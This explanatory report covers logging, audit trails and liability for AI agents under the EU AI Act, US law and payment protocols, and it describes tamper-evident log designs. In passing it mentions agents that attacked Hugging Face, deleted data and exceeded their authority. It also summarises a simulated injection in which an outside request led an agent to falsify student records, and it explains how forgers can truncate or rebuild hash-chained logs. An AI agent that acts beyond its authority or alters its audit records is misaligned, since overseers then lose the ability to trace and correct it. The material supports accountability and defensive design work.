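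The log also needs to identify the version of the system that ran. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to establish which model version, prompt templates and settings were active and who had approved them. In many companies, they write, this information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails. Article 12 covers some of it by referring to "substantial modification", but a provider could easily consider a two-line prompt change too small to log, even if it altered every later ranking.

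### A recruitment agent that calls a screening service

Suppose the garden-pump company advertises for a service technician and receives 200 applications. It uses an agent that a software company sells for recruitment. The agent sends each CV to another company's screening service, gets back a score from 0 to 100 and proposes ten people for interview. A manager approves the list.

Marta Novak, who has repaired pumps for twelve years, isn't on the shortlist. The screening service gave her 41 points after subtracting 20 for a two-year gap in her CV, when she was looking after a child. The agent's log contains her CV, score and rank, but only the screening company's log contains the deduction.

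| Company | Role under the Act | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment company | Provider of the agent | The agent's logs under its control, for at least six months |
| Pump company | Deployer of the agent | The agent's logs under its control, for at least six months; nothing if they all stay with the recruitment company |
| Screening company, if AI produces the score | Provider of a second high-risk system | Its own logs under its control, for at least six months |
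| Screening company, if fixed rules produce the score | Supplier of a tool | No log under the Act, only what its contracts require |
| Model provider | Supplier of a model | No log under these articles, only what its contracts require |

Providers must keep the logs under Article 19 of the EU AI Act (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and deployers must keep them under Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

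Six months may be too short for Novak. If the pump company rejects her in January and an equality body takes up her complaint in September, a company that keeps its logs for exactly six months will have deleted the January logs in July. She could argue that a longer period is "appropriate" for hiring, where disputes often start late. The companies could reply that they shouldn't store 200 people's CVs longer than they need to.

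The screening company's duty depends on its technology. Evaluating candidates is a high-risk use, so if the company's service is AI, the company is itself a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A program that subtracts 20 points for any gap of more than a year, because a person wrote that rule, probably doesn't meet this definition. If it doesn't, the Act wouldn't require anyone to record the deduction, even though Novak would lose the same 20 points.

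The roles also change if the pump company connects the screening service to a general assistant itself instead of using specialist software. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The pump company may therefore become the provider by setting up the assistant to rank applicants, and it would then be responsible for the logging functions of software it can't alter.

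The assistant's original provider would normally have to help the pump company by sharing technical documentation and known failure modes and giving access for testing. But it does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence saying so in the terms of use could leave the pump company with all the duties and no right to help. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this article, which could clarify when giving an assistant new instructions counts as changing its purpose.

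### Whether the duty follows control

Articles 19 and 26 both require a company to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An obvious objection is that a company without control has no duty, so the law leaves in place whatever arrangement the software already has. If the recruitment company stores everything on its own servers and offers no download, the pump company has no logs to keep and no record of why it rejected Novak. A cautious employer might even prefer this, and leave an optional export switched off, as Claude Cowork's default settings allow, to avoid acquiring logs it would have to keep.

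The objection is only partly right about the agent's own log. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events, regardless of who controls the log. The log will normally be on the provider's or the deployer's servers, and whichever of them controls it must keep it. Nobody might have to keep it if a hosting company holds it and neither the provider nor the deployer controls it. The more common problem is that the log exists but the employer deploying the agent can't read it, because Article 19 doesn't require the provider to give the deployer a copy.

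Article 13 of the Act requires the provider's instructions for use to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. If the recruitment company's instructions tell customers to turn on the log export, an employer that leaves it off is in breach. The Act can therefore require an employer to take control of the logs, but only if the provider has built the export.

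Who must keep the logs also depends on what "control" means, which the two retention articles don't settle. It could mean only having the files, or it could include being able to get them, for example by changing a setting or using a right in the contract. The broader reading makes more sense, because otherwise a customer could avoid the duty by unticking a box.

### What supplier agreements can add

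The objection is stronger for the screening company's record, especially if its scoring isn't AI. Article 25(4) of the Act addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, from the Act's explanatory introduction, says these suppliers have "an important role to play". The July amendment explicitly named AI models and made breaches punishable by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher).

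An agreement would solve much of Novak's problem if it required the screening company to record every deduction, store it under the application number for two years and deliver it within ten days of a request. The recruitment company could then explain the 41 points even if the screening program is too simple to count as AI.

But Article 25(4) doesn't mention logs or retention periods. The help only has to be enough for the provider to meet its own obligations, so the screening company could argue that a list of its scoring rules is sufficient and that it needn't keep each applicant's result. The agreement is between the provider and the supplier, so the pump company needs a separate contractual right to the record. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, and it would be sensible to include a clause on logs.

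It is also unclear who would pay a fine. The new penalty covers the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as anyone in a listed role, such as provider, deployer, importer or distributor. A company that supplies an ordinary program may have none of these roles, so a regulator might be able to fine the recruitment company for lacking an agreement but not the supplier that refused to sign one. Suppliers that offer a tool to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

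The larger difficulty is that a written agreement requires the provider to know its suppliers in advance. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study by a Brussels think tank, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. An agent can make them more so. If a customer adds a screening service from a directory of connectors, the agent may be sending it CVs the next day, before the recruitment company has heard of the service.

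Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs alone, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Supplier agreements suit organisations that have accepted common rules. They help little when an agent finds a screening service on the open internet. In that case, the recruitment company would have to block unknown services or accept that it may never see their records.

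### Who can demand the record

National authorities will supervise most recruitment agents. The AI Office will supervise an agent when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the agent and its model. For example, it would supervise a hiring agent that Anthropic built on Claude, but not one that an independent software company built on Claude.

The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and require staff to explain them. It may also order a company under its supervision to keep any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, but that won't recover logs the company has already deleted. The Office generally has five years to act on an infringement, while the Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months, so a company could lawfully delete the evidence four and a half years before the Office's time runs out.

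A national equality body that takes up Novak's complaint can request information through the market surveillance authority, which can ask the provider or the deployer for it if necessary. Novak herself can complain to an authority, and her employer has to tell her that it used such a system. The Act also entitles her to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. The logging articles don't entitle her to the log, though data protection law may entitle her to the personal data in it.

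### Singapore puts the task on the orchestrator

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, by contrast makes the orchestrator responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. In Novak's case, the orchestrator would be the recruitment company. It would have to make sure that its entry for her application could be matched with the screening company's, for instance by sending the application number with the CV and having the screening company store it.

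The AI Act contains no such duty. The recruitment company and the screening company could each keep a complete log for six months and satisfy Articles 12 and 19 even if nobody could tell which entries belonged together. The Singapore report is also more specific about what to log, advising developers to record tool calls, their parameters and results, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected.

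But the Consensus has no legal force. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on it after a scientific meeting in May 2026, and it describes itself as "not a policy document". An orchestrator that ignores it pays no fine. The Consensus also doesn't give the orchestrator a right to the vendor's records, so the recruitment company would still need a contract.

Bengio and colleagues also overstate the law's progress when they conclude that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12, the clearest legal text they cite, requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tampering. A provider could keep the log in a file that any administrator can edit and still comply with Article 12's wording, though the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements might prohibit this.

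Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The passage that Bengio and colleagues quote advises organisations to extend identity management to agents, to track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. This would help an investigator find the company behind an action. The framework is also voluntary, but companies that follow it remain subject to Singapore's ordinary laws.

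### Liability in a chain of three companies

Rules on keeping logs don't determine who pays for a loss. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence, but it covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help Novak.

In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. Srinivasan argues on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that lawmakers and courts still assume one developer, one agent and one user. That assumption fails when an agent hands work to other companies' agents, because no human chose the particular combination of agents that did the job.

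Suppose a homeowner in California asks a household assistant to replace a valve on a garden pump. The assistant consults another company's diagnosis agent, which replies that the valve must withstand the pressure of "40 m" of water. The assistant passes "40" without the unit to a third company's parts agent, which reads it as feet and orders a valve rated for less than a third of the required pressure. The valve bursts and floods the cellar.

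The diagnosis company's log contains "40 m" and the parts company's log contains "40". Comparing them shows that the unit was lost between the two calls, even if the assistant's company has deleted its own log. Vendors' records alone do not usually reveal an orchestrator's mistake. They can here only because the assistant called one vendor before the error and another after it, and both kept the exact text.

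Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because this applies to any defendant that fits the description, it would bar all three companies from using that defence, though Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which of them loses it. None of them is automatically liable. Each can still dispute what caused the flood, whether the company could have foreseen it and how much the others contributed. Any of these arguments may depend on the logs.

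Under the *component parts doctrine*, a supplier of a part is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product unless the part was defective or the supplier took a substantial role in building it into the product. The diagnosis company would rely on this doctrine because its answer was correct and included the unit. The parts company is in a weaker position because a service that accepts a length without a unit is arguably defective. The assistant's company looks most like the manufacturer that put the parts together.

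A court would first have to accept that these services are products, which is far from certain for software. Srinivasan adds that the doctrine assumes fixed parts that someone selected in advance, whereas the assistant chose its services while working. This difference is real but needn't excuse the assistant's company, which designed the system to pick services and pass data between them. A court could examine whether the company had tested that design on data with missing units.

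Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Srinivasan writes that the doctrine requires a principal who authorised the specific action, and that a chain of agents breaks this authorisation. The usual rule doesn't require specific authorisation. A delivery company can be liable when its driver runs a red light, even if it forbade drivers to do so. The bigger obstacle to applying the doctrine to AI agents is that software isn't an employee. In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's agent as a tool and not a person, although the court was interpreting a hacking law, not this doctrine. The diagnosis and parts companies are independent businesses, and a company that hires an independent business usually isn't liable for that business's mistakes.

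The homeowner would therefore do better to claim that the assistant's company was itself careless. Discrimination law can work differently. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant's claim proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* on the theory that a supplier of screening software had acted as the employers' agent. If Novak had applied for a job in California, she might have been able to sue the screening company as well as the employer.

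If several companies are liable for the flood, California generally lets the homeowner recover the whole economic loss from any one of them. The homeowner still has to prove that at least one company was at fault. Srinivasan considers it nearly impossible for a court to divide the loss without a record of what passed between the agents. That is too pessimistic about the homeowner, who can recover the economic loss before it is divided, but the companies do need the record to settle their shares.

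Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. One suggested liability rule would presume that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This presumption is attractive because it would give the developer a strong reason to keep a good log, which would be its best defence. But it would be harsh if the vendor's software made the mistake and the vendor refused to release its records. A fair version would give the developer a right to the vendor's log entries for the disputed call.

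### A stricter rule for American brokers

The United States has long had a record-keeping rule that doesn't depend on control. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to *broker-dealers*, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. They must keep copies of communications relating to their business and a record of each client order for at least three years. They must keep some other records, such as ledgers, for at least six years.

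A broker whose agent emails clients and places orders has to keep the emails and order records, even if the agent runs on another company's servers. The broker can hire someone else to store them but is still responsible for keeping them. The storage company generally has to give the SEC a written undertaking about access to the records. A broker that can't get the records out of an agent therefore can't lawfully use it for this work. Under the AI Act, a deployer in the same position wouldn't have to keep the log.

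The rule also requires the broker to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite, or with an audit trail that shows every change and deletion and allows the original to be recreated. Article 12 of the AI Act has no comparable requirement.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, discussed agents in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents might act beyond the authority their users intended, and that long chains of reasoning could make results hard to trace. It created no new record-keeping rules but suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and where to require human approval.

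Agents still leave gaps in the brokers' records. An email to a client is clearly a business communication, but it is less clear whether the term covers an employee's instruction to an internal assistant or a draft order the assistant rejected. The rule also doesn't bind a market-data service just because the agent calls it. If a client loses money because that service returned a wrong price, the broker will have the order and the email but may have to ask the service for proof of the price.

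## Signed and shared records that do not rely on the orchestrator alone

An American broker has to store its records so that later changes are visible, but the broker still writes them. An orchestrator could store its log of the pump company's refund just as securely, even if it had omitted or miscopied the prompt "Refund this order?" The pump company and the payment vendor need evidence that doesn't depend on the orchestrator's word. Engineers have proposed using approvals that the user signs before the agent acts, logs that expose later edits, and signed records that the company receiving the call keeps itself.

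All of these designs use a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code called a *hash*. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. A company that stored only the hash of an order can therefore check later whether a document is the original order.

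### What the shopper signs in Google's payment protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a store and a payment company check that a person authorised an agent's purchase. In the earlier example, a shopper wanted gardening gloves in size L and got size M with express delivery. Suppose this time that the store and the agent both support AP2. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version, divides the work among five roles.

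| Role | In the glove purchase | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The shopper's assistant | Finds the gloves and puts the order together |
| Merchant | The store | Signs the exact order and checks the authorisation to buy it |
| Credential provider | The shopper's digital wallet | Releases payment details after checking the authorisation to pay |
| Merchant payment processor | The store's payment company | Checks that the payment belongs to this order and processes it |
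| Trusted surface | An approval screen on the shopper's phone | Shows the order and obtains the shopper's consent |

One company can play several of these roles, so the assistant's maker may also supply the approval screen. The screen must run on ordinary code without a language model because the specification treats any agent as a potential attacker.

The shopper's approval takes the form of a *mandate*, a signed document that other companies can verify. A checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the store. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. If the shopper is present, the purchase works like this:

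1. The store sends the assistant a signed order for gloves in size M with express delivery, at 31 euros.
2. The assistant fills in both mandates and passes them to the approval screen.
3. The screen shows the shopper the contents, checks her identity, for example by fingerprint, and signs both mandates with her key. Both contain a hash of the store's order, which links them.
4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the store.
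5. The store compares the mandate with its own order, and the processor checks the payment mandate. Each then returns a signed receipt.

The shopper could have noticed the wrong size at the third step, but the pump company's employee had no such chance because the orchestrator's prompt left out the amount.

If the shopper wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs *open* mandates in advance. These set limits, such as a list of acceptable size-L gloves and a budget of 20 euros, and name the agent's public key. Once the agent finds a suitable pair, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with its own key and sends the store the relevant open and closed mandates. The store has to check the order against every limit, so it should refuse an order for size M. If the store can't tell whether an order meets her wishes, it can require her to come back and confirm.

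AP2 also allows a weaker arrangement. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the company behind the agent can sign with its own key instead of the shopper's if the other parties have listed it as a trusted provider. The store then relies on the orchestrator's word again, although the orchestrator can't later deny what it signed.

### A dispute over the gloves

| Document | Who signs it | Who may be able to supply it |
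|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | The shopper, or the agent's maker on her behalf; the agent signs the closed version if she is away | Shopping agent, merchant |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Shopping agent, merchant |
| Payment mandate | The same as for the checkout mandate | Shopping agent, credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Shopping agent, credential provider, card network, payment processor |

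Suppose the shopper tells her bank that she never ordered size M. The payment mandate shows the amount but doesn't list the gloves, so an investigator has to get the checkout mandate from the store or the assistant. The investigator recalculates the hash of the store's signed order and checks that it matches both mandates. Each receipt also has to match its mandate, so AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires the receipt to include the mandate's hash.

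If the documents match, the result depends on what she signed. If she signed a closed mandate for size M herself, the store has a good defence. If she signed an open mandate that allowed only size L, the store should have refused the order. The hardest case is an open mandate that listed size M because the assistant misunderstood her. She approved the mistake, but the mandate doesn't contain her original request, so the evidence against the assistant is still in the orchestrator's conversation log.

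A signature proves only which order the approval screen signed. A faulty screen could display size L and sign for size M, so AP2 goes a little too far in calling matching documents evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw.

The specification leaves out how long companies must keep the mandates, how a bank can obtain them and how to resolve the dispute. It notes that an automatic way to request a checkout mandate by transaction number would be very useful, but doesn't define one. A store could therefore follow AP2 exactly and still delete the mandate before the shopper complains. The two mandates also cover only purchases, so the pump company's 960-euro refund would need a similar document of its own.

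### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Most of what agents do in offices isn't a purchase, and nobody would sign a mandate for each database lookup. For these actions, a company can at least make its log *tamper-evident*, so that a later change shows. The usual method is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry, H is the hash function and || joins two texts before hashing. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund in euros and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero.

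| Entry | Refund | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 960 to 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 × 31 + 40 = 40, so 040 | 040 |
| 2 | 960 | 40 × 31 + 960 = 2,200, so 200 | 40 × 31 + 480 = 1,720, so 720 |
| 3 | 120 | 200 × 31 + 120 = 6,320, so 320 | 720 × 31 + 120 = 22,440, so 440 |

If a forger changes only the amount, the stored hash of 200 no longer matches the entry. If the forger also recalculates the later hashes, the file is consistent again, but it now ends in 440 instead of 320. Anyone outside the company who had noted the original 320 can prove that the log has changed, but if nobody outside has a copy of that number, the forgery succeeds.

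Suppose the agent had also issued a refund of 75 euros, but the logging software never received a record of it. The chain would still read 040, 200, 320 and pass every check, because the calculation covers only the entries in the chain. A forger can also remove the last entry, leaving a valid chain that ends in 200.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds a hash chain for agents. Each entry has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, the human approval, the command that ran, its effect, the documents and environment behind it, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The approval field records who approved the action, when, and what prompt they saw. Such a field could have shown whether anyone had approved the deletion at PocketOS.

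The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning text varies between model versions and raises privacy concerns, and that the model provider may forbid customers to log it. These are fair reasons, but the omission makes it harder to find out why an agent acted as it did. METR's investigators relied on such text to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

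After every 100 entries, the recorder seals a batch. It hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left for the whole batch. This structure, called a *Merkle tree*, lets someone prove that an entry belongs to the batch by supplying about seven hashes instead of the other 99 entries. The recorder combines each batch's hash with the previous one, which makes a second chain. It publishes the 32-byte result and a pointer to the previous result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. None of the log's contents go on the blockchain.

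To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries at ten positions.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | With public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different people different logs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

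Checking the chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry, as in the toy example. These percentages mostly confirm that the program works as the mathematics predicts, and they apply only if the attacker can't replace the evidence used for checking. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, only a copy kept elsewhere will reveal the cut.

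Recording an event typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. The paper's summary presents the larger figures as additions to ordinary logging, but they are totals. Signing the code for publication added about 26 milliseconds per batch, which a real product could do in the background. At the fees and prices the paper assumes, publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If an agent performs one action per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of recent activity unprotected.

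The structured fields also made searching easier. A text search for safety checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. But Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incidents and the questions, and they compared the recorder with plain text instead of a commercial logging product.

The blockchain is most useful to companies that have never agreed on a neutral party. The pump company and its orchestrator already have a contract, which could name a timestamping service to store the same codes more simply. Neither option gives the pump company the log. A published code proves that the orchestrator committed to some record at a certain time, but if the orchestrator loses the entries or refuses to hand them over, the pump company can't recover them from the code.

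### A log that customers can check themselves

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a smaller open-source tool by Brian Kuan for companies that sell agents. A vendor whose product is an agent, such as CoCounsel, could use it to record tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. A customer can check the file without a key, an account or the vendor's permission. That would help a law firm whose only other evidence is the vendor's own description of what happened. To protect private data, the tool stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original values.

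The seller still runs the recorder, so it could delete an embarrassing day's entries and recalculate the chain. Kuan proposes a *witness*, an outside party that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the witness noted 5,000 entries on Tuesday evening and the file for the same period has 4,800 on Friday, the customer knows that entries are missing. The witness can't detect an action that the tool never recorded. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, so he has an interest in stressing the need for one, but the need follows from how hash chains work.

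### Records from everyone in the chain

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, May 2026) proposes that every participant record its own part. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Users, agents and outside services would send their records to an auditing service, which would sign them and file them in a log that nobody can rewrite. An auditor could later put the records together. The draft defines four types of record.

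| Record | What it covers | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, answers, approvals and refusals | The sentence about one broken pump, the prompt and the click |
| Action | A call, recorded where it takes effect | The refund |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another | The assistant's permission to act for the employee, Jana Weber |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what the agent may do | A new refund limit, or a cancelled token |

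The last type fills a gap in all the logs described so far, which rarely show what limit applied at a given moment. With the draft's sample fields, the action record for Weber's refund could look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "8f3c1a9e5d7b42c6a0e4f19b6d2c7385",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T14:02:09Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "office-assistant" },
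  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "jana.weber" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "payments.example",
    "operation": "create_refund"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["jana.weber", "office-assistant"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["refund.create"],
    "expires_at": "2026-09-14T15:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The `parent_id` points to the interaction record with Weber's request, so an auditor can trace the refund to the sentence that caused it. The sample has no field for the call's arguments, so the 960 euros would be missing. The field names are only placeholders, and a later version could easily add one for the arguments.

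The interaction record is the weak point. The draft assigns it to the user but describes it as produced by "user-facing systems". In the refund case that system is the assistant, so the wording of the prompt would still come from the orchestrator. Filing the record immediately would stop the orchestrator from changing it after a complaint, but wouldn't show that it was accurate when it was filed.

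The September revision, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), adds a simpler option, in which two companies' agents send their records directly to each other while they work. Each company then has the other's version from before anyone knew there would be a dispute. In the revision's example, a user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. The user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled and, without linked records, can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

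### The receiving company's signed log

A company that receives a request can keep its own signed record without waiting for a shared auditing service. Nguyen and Husain (2026) designed and tested such a system in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. Each organisation issues digital certificates to its own agents. To work together, two organisations exchange only the public keys needed to check those certificates. The calling agent signs its request. The receiving organisation checks the signature and certificate, confirms that its own agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions, and applies its own rules to each tool call.

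The design then writes every allowed action into a hash chain. The receiving organisation signs each entry, which contains the calling agent's identifier, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments. Refused actions aren't logged in the same way, although a record of a refused 960-euro refund could be just as useful to an investigator. The entry also leaves out who delegated the task, so it identifies the assistant but not Weber.

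Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations as departments of a university, each with a team of five agents. They ran 14 kinds of attack on two of the organisations, using five language models, five wordings and three repetitions. In one attack, an organisation told another to change its records to show that a student had graduated. The receiving agent saved the change when the system was absent, but when it was present, a rule against changes requested from outside blocked the agent's attempt to save.

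The full system stopped 84 percent of attacks, up from 43 percent without it. For the 11 attacks tested in every configuration, the figure rose from 40 to 80 percent. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. The models tested included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old, and four of the five models that judged the results were also tested.

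These figures measure how well the system blocks attacks, and the log plays no part in blocking them. Nguyen and Husain tested the log separately and only briefly. It exposed every changed entry and forged signature they tried, but not entries deleted from the end. All eight simulated organisations wrote to one shared log, whereas real ones would each keep their own, so the experiment didn't test what happens when two companies' logs disagree.

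### Five calls in one log and four in the other

Suppose the payment vendor and the orchestrator both keep hash-chained logs, and the pump company compares their entries for one afternoon. Both chains pass every check, but the vendor's log has five refund calls with the assistant's token and the orchestrator's has four.

| Vendor's log | Refund | Task number ends in | Orchestrator's log |
|---|---|---|---|
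| 14:02:07 | 40 euros, payment A | a1 | 14:02:05 |
| 14:02:09 | 960 euros, payment B | 85 | 14:02:08 |
| 14:10:30 | 120 euros, payment C | c3 | 14:10:29 |
| 14:10:41 | 120 euros, payment C | c3 | No entry |
| 14:31:12 | 75 euros, payment D | d9 | 14:31:10 |

The mismatch proves that at least one log is incomplete or wrong. Neither hash chain could show this, because a chain on its own can't reveal a missing entry. But the mismatch doesn't prove that the orchestrator hid a refund. The assistant's network software may have resent the call after a slow reply but logged it only once. The orchestrator may have failed to record a second call, or deleted the entry and rebuilt its chain. Another program may have used a copied token. The vendor may have logged one call twice or made one up.

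The pump company's bank statement can show whether the vendor made a second refund. If 120 euros left the account only once, the vendor has to explain its second entry for payment C. If the money left twice, the question is who asked for the second refund. A signed request in the vendor's log would help answer that, because the vendor couldn't have created the signature without the agent's key. The signature has to cover a number unique to the request, though, or the vendor could reuse the earlier signature. An outside witness could also have stored the orchestrator's count. If the witness noted four entries at 14:35, the orchestrator didn't remove a fifth after that time.

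The pump company can find the unmatched call only because both logs contain the task number from MCP's trace field. Without it, the company could easily pair the wrong entries, because the two clocks differ by a second or two and both refunds are for 120 euros. Both refunds carry the task number c3, so the investigator knows that they belong to the same task and which session to open.

If the field has the same step number in both calls, the software probably sent one call twice. If the step numbers differ, the agent probably made two separate calls. A call with a task number that the orchestrator never issued probably came from another program, although a thief who had seen a genuine number could copy it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that companies put the number in the access token, which would make it harder to fake because an identity service issues the token.

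The company also has to compare individual entries, because the totals would still match if each log lacked a different call. The comparison covers only what both sides could see, so it can't recover the prompt, a plan the model rejected, or a call to a vendor that keeps no log.

### Omission, collusion and stolen keys

AP2 offers the best protection against a missing record, because the store has to refuse the sale if it doesn't receive the record, called a mandate. A log offers this protection only if the service also refuses unlogged calls. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending every action through a gateway on special hardware that can prove which program it is running, so that an operator can't quietly switch off the recorder. They haven't built this yet.

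A second log helps only if the companies don't collude. If the orchestrator and the payment vendor both leave out the second refund of 120 euros, their logs will match. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve collusion among all participants, or the case of a service that refuses to record what happened. In AP2, a store and an agent's maker that signs on behalf of users could together produce valid documents for an order the shopper never saw. This would be much harder if only her phone could sign. For payments, the bank statement is a useful third record because neither company writes it.

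Anyone who steals an agent's key can sign as that agent until the other companies stop accepting the key. An open mandate with a small budget and an early expiry date limits the damage. A stolen logging key is worse because, as Nguyen and Husain point out, the thief can write a completely different history with valid signatures. Codes that the company published or gave to a witness before the theft still protect the older entries.

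### Privacy and cost

AP2 handles privacy better than the general logs because it splits the information. The store sees the items, the payment companies see the payment, and each sees only the limits it needs to check. Flight Recorder encrypts the details and gives each entry its own key, so an auditor can read three entries in a batch of 100 without seeing the rest. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the batch's key, the auditor can read all 100.

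A hash can hide a long letter well, but it hides a price poorly, because someone who knows the other details of a refund could find any amount up to 1,000 euros in at most 100,000 guesses. AP2 prevents this guessing by requiring the store to sign the order with a method that adds randomness. In the auditing architecture, even a receipt with no content shows that an interaction took place. To stop services from combining their records through a shared task number, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different number. The disadvantage is that only someone who holds the list of matching numbers can then compare the logs.

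Permanent logs also conflict with people's right to have their data deleted. Flight Recorder can destroy the encryption key and leave only unreadable text, but Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this always satisfies European data protection law.

Computing time is a weak reason to refuse any of this. Nguyen and Husain's checks take 174 microseconds, about 0.02 percent of a one-second model call. Storing the original entries, looking after the keys and persuading other companies to adopt the same format cost far more. An orchestrator that pays for all this also creates evidence that others may use against it.

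### Adoption by late 2026

Payment mandates have the most industry support. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. Mastercard has contributed a related design, Verifiable Intent. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how people give and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence.

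Few payments include this evidence so far. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a wider shopping protocol, defines the mandates as an optional extension that applies only if both the store and the agent's platform support it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that stores, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised, and that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing its own way to share it. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. A store may therefore have to support several kinds of proof, and an investigator may have to read them all.

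The general audit designs are less mature. Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. Kuan told Zorz that halo-record's users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out, though he expects pressure from insurers and AIUC-1, a standard that requires tamper-evident logs. Nguyen and Husain released their system as open source, but their results come from the simulation, not the released package.

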